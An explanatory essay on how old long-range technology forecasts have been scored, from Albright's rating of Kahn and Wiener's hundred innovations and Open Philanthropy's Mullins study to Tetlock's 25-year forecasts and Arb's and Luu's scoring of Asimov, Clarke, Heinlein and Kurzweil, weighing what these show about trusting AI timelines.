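# Scoring past technology forecasts to judge long-range forecasts about AI

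## How is an old forecast scored, and what did Albright find in The Year 2000?

Retrospective scoring is the practice of judging old forecasts right or wrong after their dates have passed. It interests people who study advanced AI because so many forecasts in that field reach decades ahead, and a forecast for 2050 can't be scored yet. These forecasts include AI timelines, which predict when AI will reach a given level, such as transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). Many older long-range forecasts, meaning those made ten or more years ahead, have come due, so people deciding how far to trust the new ones can at least check how the old ones did.

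In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the twentieth century. Kahn was known as a nuclear strategist at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned to the study of the future. His biographer called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Luke Muehlhauser was then studying the record of long-range forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

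An earlier version of the list came out the same summer in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Kahn and Wiener wrote there that most people would accept the first 25 items as progress, while the next 25 were controversial because, for example, they threatened privacy or helped nuclear weapons to spread. They included the last 50 because the items were interesting in themselves, and to show how easily one could fill a list of a hundred. They wrote that no item on the list was merely an obvious minor improvement on what already existed.

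### Eight judges and a five-point scale

Thirty-five years later, Albright (2002) scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* He recruited eight experts from a range of scientific fields, some with industrial and some with academic backgrounds, who independently rated all hundred items. A rating of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, 3 ("Not Yet") one that might still come true, 4 ("Oops") one that was wrong, and 5 ("What?") one that left the judge wondering what the authors had been thinking. Albright averaged the eight ratings for each item and counted the item as accurate if the mean was 2 or lower.

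About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The hit rate, or the share of scored forecasts judged correct, was therefore about 45%, counting every forecast on the list. Near misses, which came partly true or came true too late, earned no credit. A judge who thought an innovation was on its way but had not arrived by 2000 would give it a 3, which pulled its mean score above the maximum for passing.

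Accuracy varied widely between fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a short record of the study on Nokia's website, lists the nine fields Albright used: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than about 50%. The forecasts outside computing must therefore have scored below the overall 45%. If computing made up a fifth of the list, for instance, the other four-fifths would have scored around 36%.

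The best and worst items fit this pattern. The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local; pervasive business use of computers; direct broadcasts from satellites to homes; and a wide range of uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, cheap ground-based missile defence, and human hibernation for hours or days. Hibernation appears twice, so one bad idea produced two misses, and cheap electronics presumably produced several hits in the same way. Because items overlap like this, the hundred on the list amount to a good deal fewer than a hundred separate tests of foresight.

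Albright attributes the gap to computing and communication technologies already being on steady trends in 1967, with capability rising and cost falling, and to those trends continuing. He advised forecasters to look for similar trends. The economist John Kay had noticed the same gap a few years earlier, when he came across the *Daedalus* version of the list, but in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) he drew a less encouraging conclusion. He thought Kahn and Wiener had also projected the historic pace of change in transport, materials and medicines, where it then slowed. Supersonic travel and personal flying platforms would also have looked like the next step on a trend in 1967. If Kay is right, a visible trend is not enough, because computing differed from aviation in that its trend lasted, and Kahn and Wiener could not have read that off a chart. Kay also points out that even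 in electronics they missed miniaturisation and expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer, so an item scored as correct can still contain a fair amount of error.

The judges differed greatly in how many of the hundred forecasts they thought had happened, and their agreement on single items depended heavily on the wording. They nearly all agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes. They agreed less about "new techniques for keeping physically fit" and for acquiring physical skills, since one judge could count almost any new exercise machine and another could reject it.

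Averaging makes the disagreement harder to see, and is doubtful anyway because the five ratings are ranked categories. "Okay" is worse than "Bingo" and better than "Not Yet", but taking a mean assumes that the two steps are the same size, which nobody has shown. Muehlhauser raises this objection in a footnote and guesses that it would not change the overall picture much, but it can matter a lot for a single item. Suppose seven judges rate an item "Okay" and one rates it "Not Yet". The mean is (7 × 2 + 3) / 8 = 2.125, so the item fails, although seven of the eight judges believe it happened. If four judges instead say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the mean is exactly 2 and the item passes on a split vote. The problem is that the scale combines whether a thing happened with how impressive it was to foresee it. Difficulty should be rated in a separate column, as a scorer's judgement, made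 with hindsight, of how far the forecast went beyond what was obvious at the time.

Some evidence supports Muehlhauser's guess. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, had earlier estimated that his own and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate, so Albright's result surprised him. He graded the same hundred items strictly himself and found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. This is a weak check because Hines knew Albright's result before he started, but he used no averages and his figure was within a few points of Albright's.

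### From hit rate to calibration

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener said they were. It would be roughly what they promised if they had given each item a 50% chance, but very poor if they had called each one nearly certain. The match between stated confidence and results is called calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 90% of the things they call 90% likely will happen. Most old forecasts come with no probabilities, or with words like "possibly" and "likely" that different readers interpret very differently. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, counts this among the main reasons it is so hard to learn from them.

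Where there are probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability of each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose Kahn and Wiener held every item on the list to be 92.5% likely. Each of the 45 hits then adds (0.925 − 1)² ≈ 0.006, and each of the 55 misses adds 0.925² ≈ 0.856. The score is

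0.45 × 0.006 + 0.55 × 0.856 ≈ 0.47.

Now suppose the authors had given every item a 50% chance. Each item would score 0.25 whether or not it came true, so the overall score would also be 0.25. Only the stated confidence differs between the two cases, since the list and the hit rate are the same. In computers and communication alone, where 80% of the forecasts were correct, the very confident version would have scored about 0.18, better than the 0.25 from giving every item a 50% chance.

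Good calibration can still be worthless. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A hit rate can be just as uninformative. Fred Charles Iklé warned in the essay printed directly after Kahn and Wiener's in Daedalus that people can make any number of trivial or useless predictions that turn out to be true. To judge whether a forecaster did anything difficult, one needs a baseline, which is a simple rival forecast of the same events, such as a trend line or a poll from the time. The obvious baseline for the hundred innovations would be a 1967 poll asking experts how likely each one was by 2000, but no such poll exists.

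### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Muehlhauser concluded in 2016 that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He starts from the book's introduction to its list of 100 forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that gave it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and usually long before, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Taken literally, this means they expected 90 to 95 of the forecasts to come true, but only about half that many did. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a 1982 review of experiments in which untrained people answered fairly hard general-knowledge questions. When they claimed to be 90% sure, they were right 70 to 80% of the time.

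Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, because he finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of such radical and specific items to happen. Perhaps the authors agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood" of happening, and meant by that a probability between 65% and 90%. They would then have expected between 58 hits (65% of 90) and 86 (90% of 95) from those items, which is still too many, but by a smaller margin.

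Albright rejects the milder reading because the book follows its main list of a hundred with a shorter list of 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener described these 25 as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to about 83%. If every item on the main list was likelier than anything on the shorter list, each had to have a probability above about 83%.

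The argument is good but not conclusive. Authors can call one list less likely than another while the two overlap at the edges, and a factor of five either way sounds more like a rough guess than a boundary. In Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener wrote of a hundred areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", which is as confident as Muehlhauser supposes, but innovation in an area is a weaker claim than the arrival of a particular machine. "New airborne vehicles" were a safe bet in 1967, unlike the giant supersonic jets that Kahn and Wiener mention in brackets after the phrase. The size of the overconfidence is therefore open to argument, but its existence is harder to dispute, since the forecasts on the main list had to be likelier on the whole than a list of roughly even bets, and fewer than half of them came true.

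Kahn and Wiener also defended themselves by denying that they were predicting. Their book was not, they wrote, "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future". The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission for which they had prepared their material, similarly wrote in his own *Daedalus* essay that there were no reliable methods of forecasting, even in technology, and that the serious work lay in defining alternatives. This fairly describes the book's scenarios, which Kahn and Wiener offered as variations to think with. It fits much less well with their list of things they called very likely and the second list, which gave betting odds.

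In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but doubts that this matters much. He disagrees with the separate complaint that they could not make interesting forecasts with a reasonable chance of coming true. He observes that hit rates of 40 to 50% have repeatedly been found for interesting forecasts, and that these rates look foolish mainly when the forecaster presented the forecasts with great confidence. He suspects that the norms of the time discouraged people from putting numbers on their doubts.

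Restating every item on Kahn and Wiener's list at 45% would correct the overconfidence and lower the Brier score from 0.47 to just under 0.25, but someone who said 50% to everything would score almost the same. Whether the restated list shows any foresight depends on how unlikely its items looked in 1967. If informed people would have given each item a 10% chance, they would have scored 0.37, and Kahn and Wiener's 45% would have reflected knowledge that others lacked. If informed people would also have said 45%, the list added nothing. No poll recorded what they expected, so we have to rely on Karnofsky's judgment that the forecasts were "interesting". There is some reason for caution about crediting the list with foresight, because hits were most common in the field where, by Albright's account, the trends were already apparent when Kahn and Wiener wrote.

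### Other counts of the same book

Leonard Richardson scored the book informally and found 27 hits and 22 partial hits among 135 items. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) counted 12 successes among 32 forecasts. Across these two scorings and the two of the hundred innovations, hit rates range from 20% to 49%.

| Scorer | Items counted | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
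|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | The 100 "very likely" innovations | Mean rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | Clearly occurred by 2000, in his own judgement | 49% (a further 25% close) |
| Richardson | 135 | His own informal judgement | 20%, or 36% with partial hits counted in full |
| Mullins | 32 forecasts precise enough to check | Event fell within a window around the forecast date | 37.5% |

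Most of the spread comes from the choice of items and scoring rules. Richardson's 135 items must include some from outside the main list, which has only a hundred, and his figure nearly doubles if partial hits count as full ones. Mullins left out vague forecasts and any whose outcome her team could not establish. She also included forecasts outside technology, such as those from 1967 on the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 and the growth of installed power in the European Economic Community.

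Mullins also treated dates differently. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the target date, unless the forecast gave a range of dates, in which case she used that range. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, the 30% rule allows roughly ten years each way, from 1990 to 2010. Under that rule, an innovation that arrived in 2008 would count as a success, though Albright's judges would have marked it "Not Yet". The judges would have accepted one that arrived in 1980, which Mullins would have rejected as too early. Even after she had set aside the vague forecasts, her analysts could check only 38% of the book's remaining forecasts without any interpretation, and 9% needed a lot of it.

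## What did Open Philanthropy learn from hundreds of long-range forecasts?

Open Philanthropy funds work on long-term problems such as pandemic preparedness, so its staff have to guess about the distant future. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016), Muehlhauser wrote that its grants depend on uncertain, subjective judgments, and that some of the work relies on speculative forecasts. He wanted to know how much to trust such forecasts. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal, with supporters of long-range forecasting listing old forecasts that looked prescient and skeptics listing failures. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to give results. He found a few systematic scorings of old forecasts, including Albright's, but thought they all had serious limitations. He therefore paid the team whose methods he found especially transparent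 to do another study, on long-range forecasts only.

That team had earlier scored technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods or had shorter horizons. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the team's hit rates were 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for those of 11 years or more. It also reports that the team dropped forecasts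 of more than 20 years as outliers because there were so few.

### The 2018 study

Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, wrote the follow-up at the analysis firm Bryce Space and Technology. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Mullins dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16, covering technology, the economy, demographics, energy, the environment and natural resources, and 761 of them were clear enough to assess. The analysts then looked for public evidence of whether and when each event had happened, normally from at least two independent sources. They reached a verdict on 435 forecasts and left the rest for lack of time or information. Before running statistical tests, they removed 12 forecasts that had missed by more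 than 23 years, which left 423. All 12 were failures, so removing them made the forecasts look slightly more accurate.

To treat vague wording consistently, the team used a fixed dictionary. "Several" meant four to ten, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. "Likely" and "probably" meant a chance above 60%, but the team scored forecasts with those words as plain predictions that the event would happen. They excluded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen. The dictionary allowed other people to repeat the scoring, but it discarded whatever doubt the forecasters had expressed.

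Of the 435 forecasts that the team could check, 152 (35%) came true within the allowed time. This excludes 326 assessable forecasts that nobody verified. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Demographic forecasts did best (41%) and economic ones worst (19%). Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. The success rate hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked: it was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

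These figures don't firmly establish that trend lines predict better than experts, or that accuracy doesn't depend on how far ahead a forecast looks.

### Did accuracy hold up with distance?

The steady hit rate is surprising because Fye and colleagues had found a drop, but the scoring rule may explain the difference. The rule allowed an error of 30% of a forecast's span, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years either way and still count as a hit, while a 33-year forecast could miss by about ten. The hit rate could therefore stay steady even if longer forecasts missed by more years.

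The appendix to the study contains the means to check this. Mullins wanted to know whether the forecasts beat an "uninformed guess", so she had to work out how often a guess would succeed. Her longest forecast reached 36 years ahead, and the worst remaining error in a date was 23 years. She added the two and assumed that each event would happen at some point in a period of 59 years, with every year equally likely. A forecast *t* years ahead succeeds if the event falls in the predicted year or within 0.3*t* years on either side, so the chance that a guess succeeds is

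(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59.

This is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 38% for a 36-year one. The average over every length from 1 to 36 years is 21%, and she compared each method with that figure. But the study had excluded forecasts of less than ten years, and averaging from 10 to 36 years instead raises the guess to 25%.

The table compares the hit rates with the chance of a lucky guess, calculated with the same formula and assuming that forecast lengths are evenly spread within each band.

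| Length of forecast | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 17% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 31% |

By this measure, ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses, while forecasts of more than 20 years did only slightly better than guesses. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that forecasts did become less accurate at longer ranges.

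Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but her test could not establish this. Her null hypothesis was that a method did at least as well as guessing, so the test could only show that a method did worse. Expert opinion succeeded in 10 of 58 forecasts, or 17%, compared with 21% for guessing. The p-value was 0.30, which means only that she couldn't show the experts did worse than guessing. A table in her appendix gives a p-value of 0.04 for the experts, which fits a success rate of about 25% for guessing and would make the experts significantly worse. The forecasts from trends, models and scenarios did beat the 21% rate convincingly.

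Even beating a random guess may not mean much. Muehlhauser writes in a footnote that he doesn't find the random-guess models convincing, either here or in the 2013 paper, and his main text suggests why. If a question has a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guess is right one time in three. Most old forecasts have no such set, so Mullins had to invent one, and her result depends on her choice. For example, one forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Nobody at the time thought this was as likely to happen in 1981 as in 2000, so beating a guess that treats all years alike takes little skill. The guess also assumes that every event will eventually happen, but the team had no date of occurrence for 187 of the 423 forecasts.

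### Trend lines against experts

The experts' poor result of 16% mostly reflects one exercise, because 60 of the 61 forecasts classed as expert opinion came from the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Gordon and Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. About a quarter of the expert forecasts looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. Some wording was also hard to interpret. One forecast said soldiers would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. This describes the bazooka, which armies had in 1942, so the analysts assumed that they were probably misreading the forecast.

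The forecasts from measured trends came from three documents. The hit rate was 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 43% for a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and 20% for a report on agriculture by the UN's food agency. Without the NASA document, the method's hit rate drops to 38%, the same as for models. The subject or the authors may matter as much as the method, and this sample is not enough to separate their effects. The sample also doesn't support the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. In the sample used for the tests, 33% of the events that experts forecast had happened by the time of the study, whether early, late or on time, compared with 67% of those forecast from measured trends.

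The unverified forecasts, which make up 43% of those the team could assess, add further uncertainty. The overall hit rate would have been 20% if all of them had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the verified forecasts were not a random sample, because a population figure is easier to look up than the state of an obscure technology. The choice of documents probably affects the hit rate even more. Using the same 30% rule, the same firm got a hit rate of 14% for long-range technology forecasts in its first study and 37% in its second.

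### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it was difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts, and gave seven reasons. The first is that many forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines." Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and at nothing else, or if it could beat people at chess. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check against measurements.

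His second reason is that even a precise forecast can be hard to check. To score a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the analysts had two sources that disagreed, one of which started at age 15. His next two reasons are the lack of stated probabilities and baselines. He also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, since even the most prominent exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results. Few studies make it possible to tell why some forecasts were better than others, as the RAND example shows. Finally, he is unsure how closely these exercises resembled his colleagues' own forecasts, which they often made quickly, in loose terms and with no past frequency to start from.

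He found that the old exercises are poor evidence of whether long-range forecasting works or fails. Karnofsky reads much the same record more favourably.

Other studies of long-range forecasts have found much higher hit rates under different rules. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, had ten Army scientists score 81 forecasts, made in the 1990s, about military technology in 2020. They report an average accuracy of 76%. The scoring was generous: a qualified prototype anywhere in the world was enough, near misses earned part marks, and Kott and Perconti had removed the original forecasters' caveats. They also describe a 2011 study in which Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 forecasts made in 1981 about mental health care and found 13 correct, or 72%. Half of the 18 were forecasts that something would not happen, so tossing a coin would have got about nine right.

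### What happened when Tetlock's forecasts came due

The forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected avoid several of these problems, because he asked precise questions and had people answer with probabilities. His Expert Political Judgment project, described in a 2005 book, covered events such as elections, economic growth and border changes. The book's "long-term" results were mostly for forecasts of three to five years, since few longer ones had come due, so they don't prove that experts can't see more than five years ahead, though readers sometimes cite the project as proof of this. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and specialists had trouble beating well-informed outsiders or simple extrapolations from past frequencies. But Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that the fall towards chance was smaller than he had assumed.

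In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored two sets of forecasts from a side project that had asked for forecasts of 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of 40 secessions and border changes. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with two baselines. One gives every event the rate at which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The other always predicts no change.

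| Question and horizon | Specialists | Others | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

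Most of the events were unlikely, so all these scores are far better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. The baselines are a fairer comparison. In 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation had half the error of the frequency baseline. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, the forecasters improved on the frequency baseline by only about 12%, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

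Tetlock and colleagues conclude only that some people could forecast some things 25 years ahead. They had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and only three countries on their list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists would have kept their lead in the scores if Iran had built a bomb before 2022.

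In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how well forecasters had separated events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear proliferation specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while scores on border changes fell from 0.86 to 0.75. They accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs certain known things to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. They also concede that the result depends on the choice of questions. Anyone can predict that Norway won't build nuclear weapons, and if every case had been as hard to call as Iran, expertise would have added almost nothing. They discuss repeating the exercise for 2024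 to 2049.

### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff began attaching numerical probabilities to their expectations in early 2016, according to *Internal Forecasts*. A typical forecast gives a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. Their Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They were well calibrated except on the eight forecasts made with more than 90% confidence. Only a little over half of those came true, but eight forecasts are weak evidence of overconfidence.

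Prieto found no clear link between accuracy and time horizon. He suspects that staff avoided distant questions that looked hopeless to predict, which would make the longer forecasts easier than they seem. The same people usually wrote and scored the forecasts, and they had left another 487 unscored past their due date. These figures are also weak evidence about long-range forecasting, because about half of the forecasts had horizons of two years or less, only 13% had horizons of four years or more, and the oldest was six years old in 2022.

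## Was the record of Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil fine or poor?

Science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century often made forecasts 50 years ahead or more, much further ahead than Open Philanthropy's staff did. In 2022 Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the forecasts of three of these writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer a common objection, which he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, and warned against choosing only those famous for getting something big right.

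Karnofsky therefore looked for people who had thought about future technology with some care but were famous for something else. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it and took the names that came up. Arb counted only their nonfiction, because their stories had made them famous. This may not remove all the bias. One reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that a novel is less likely to become a classic if its imagined future soon looks ridiculous, so good foresight may have helped make these three famous.

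### How Arb scored the three writers

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and searched them for forecasts by hand and with pattern-matching software. The team and its contractors marked each forecast as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and dropped any unrelated to technology. Most of the forecasts had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts, so many verdicts depend partly on a deadline the writer never set.

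Arb also promised $5 for every spreadsheet cell that it changed after a correction. One reader questioned Arb's verdict of "right" on Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb agreed to change the verdict to "ambiguous". The same reader thought Arb was too harsh in giving a "wrong" to Heinlein's 1949 remark that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb kept that verdict because Heinlein was writing about travel for ordinary people, including a frail aunt who retires to the Moon.

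The table gives the counts for forecasts of 30 years or more.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate with that group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's forecasts were 44% correct if the ambiguous ones are left out (23 / (23 + 29)) and 35% correct if they are counted as wrong (23 / (23 + 29 + 14)). The stricter rule lowers Asimov's score the most because about a fifth of his forecasts were ambiguous, compared with a tenth of Heinlein's. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) summarizes Arb's results as showing that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

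Arb scored forecasts such as those Asimov made in 1964 about 2014. He was right that people would use phone screens for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books", but wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel "a foot or two off the ground".

### Were the hits difficult?

Arb rated each forecast's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the forecast was already generally known, a 2 that experts agreed on it, and a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend. A 4 meant "above trend, or oddly detailed", and a 5 meant "prescient, no trend to go off". Leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult forecasts (those rated 4 or 5) right, Clarke got 14 of 24, and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

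On their other forecasts, the three writers did almost equally well, with hit rates of 42% for Asimov, 45% for Clarke and 42% for Heinlein. Heinlein's poor overall result therefore comes almost entirely from his boldest forecasts. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult forecasts than on easy ones. The scorers knew how things had turned out, and people rarely call a failed forecast "prescient", so the difficulty ratings may partly reflect success. The ratings were also unstable. While Karnofsky was drafting his essay, Arb lowered from 4 to 3 the rating of Clarke's successful 1964 forecast that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Karnofsky disagreed and thought this forecast more impressive than any of Clarke's hits that were still rated 4.

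Karnofsky also gives separate results for difficult forecasts that had a definite date and concerned only what technology could do. Asimov got five of these right and one wrong, and four were ambiguous. Five out of six is 83%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, even if the forecasts are independent. If the four ambiguous forecasts count as wrong, he got five out of ten. Clarke got six out of eleven, with an interval of about 28% to 79%. Heinlein has only one clear result, a miss.

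Karnofsky calls Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "mediocre" as a group but not "hopeless". He judges that Asimov did impressively, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between. He found many of Clarke's forecasts too technical about rocketry to interpret easily, and thought many of Clarke's hits amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting. One of Heinlein's hits was that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two forecasts was likely to be right.

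He admits this is a judgment call, since there was no baseline to compare the writers with. He also chose not to have Arb record how confident the writers sounded, so the study can't show whether they were well calibrated.

### Luu's objections and his own scoring

The software engineer Dan Luu disputed Karnofsky's verdict later in 2022. He would leave out ambiguous forecasts but count near misses as wrong. Arb put both in one group, so its totals don't show what each writer would score under Luu's rule. Each score must lie between the two hit rates in the table, though. Luu accepts that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists he had scored himself.

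His more serious objection is to the wording of the forecasts. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. It gave the same mark to a statement that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, and to one that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu wouldn't have scored the first two, because nothing could have proved them wrong, and he thinks the third only extends an existing trend. Arb noted that the forecasts were usually very vague and that almost none gave a year by which a technology would pass a stated threshold. Luu therefore objects to Karnofsky using these hit rates to support precise forecasts about AI. The hit rates would probably be somewhat lower without the vague forecasts, because vague statements are more likely to be marked right than wrong,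 but Luu gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how much lower.

Luu had taken his own futurists from a list on Wikipedia so that he wouldn't be choosing them by their results. Only three had made enough checkable forecasts for him to give a percentage:

- Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, got 8 of 79 right, or 10%.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting exponential progress in computing, got 4 of 59, or 7%.
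- The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%.

Luu found the forecasts of Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt too vague to score, and Buckminster Fuller made too few that Luu could judge. He graded only the introduction and one chapter of a book by Dixon, and he stopped about halfway through Kaku's.

Luu's rule was to read each forecast as written. Every part had to be true, and he left out anything the author said only "may" happen. For example, Kurzweil forecast that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because he thought only the books part was true. But he did not apply the rule consistently. He gave Kurzweil credit for voice commands because they technically existed in 2009, though he thought the forecast wrong in spirit. He marked wrong a forecast about computers making their own art because it wasn't close in spirit, though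 he allowed that it might be technically true. Another careful scorer could easily get a different figure, though probably still a low one.

Everyone Luu had scored from the list did badly, so he picked some successful forecasters from memory for comparison. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for forecasts made in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, which Luu attributes mostly to Caplan taking the safe side against people with unrealistic views. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave too few dates for a score, but Luu thought their picture of the future was very accurate. Luu admits that choosing people this way, which is close to what Cowen had warned against, could introduce several biases. He doubts that Yegge was just lucky, because Yegge's forecasts stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years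 ahead, so his score is weak evidence about long-range forecasts.

### Kurzweil's score under different rules

Several people have scored the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Their results range from 3% to 94%.

The highest accuracy figures for Kurzweil's forecasts are his own. In January 2010 he said he had made 108 forecasts for 2009, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% together. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 forecasts for 2009 from the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed an accuracy of 86%. The count evidently depends on how the scorer divides up a book's sentences.

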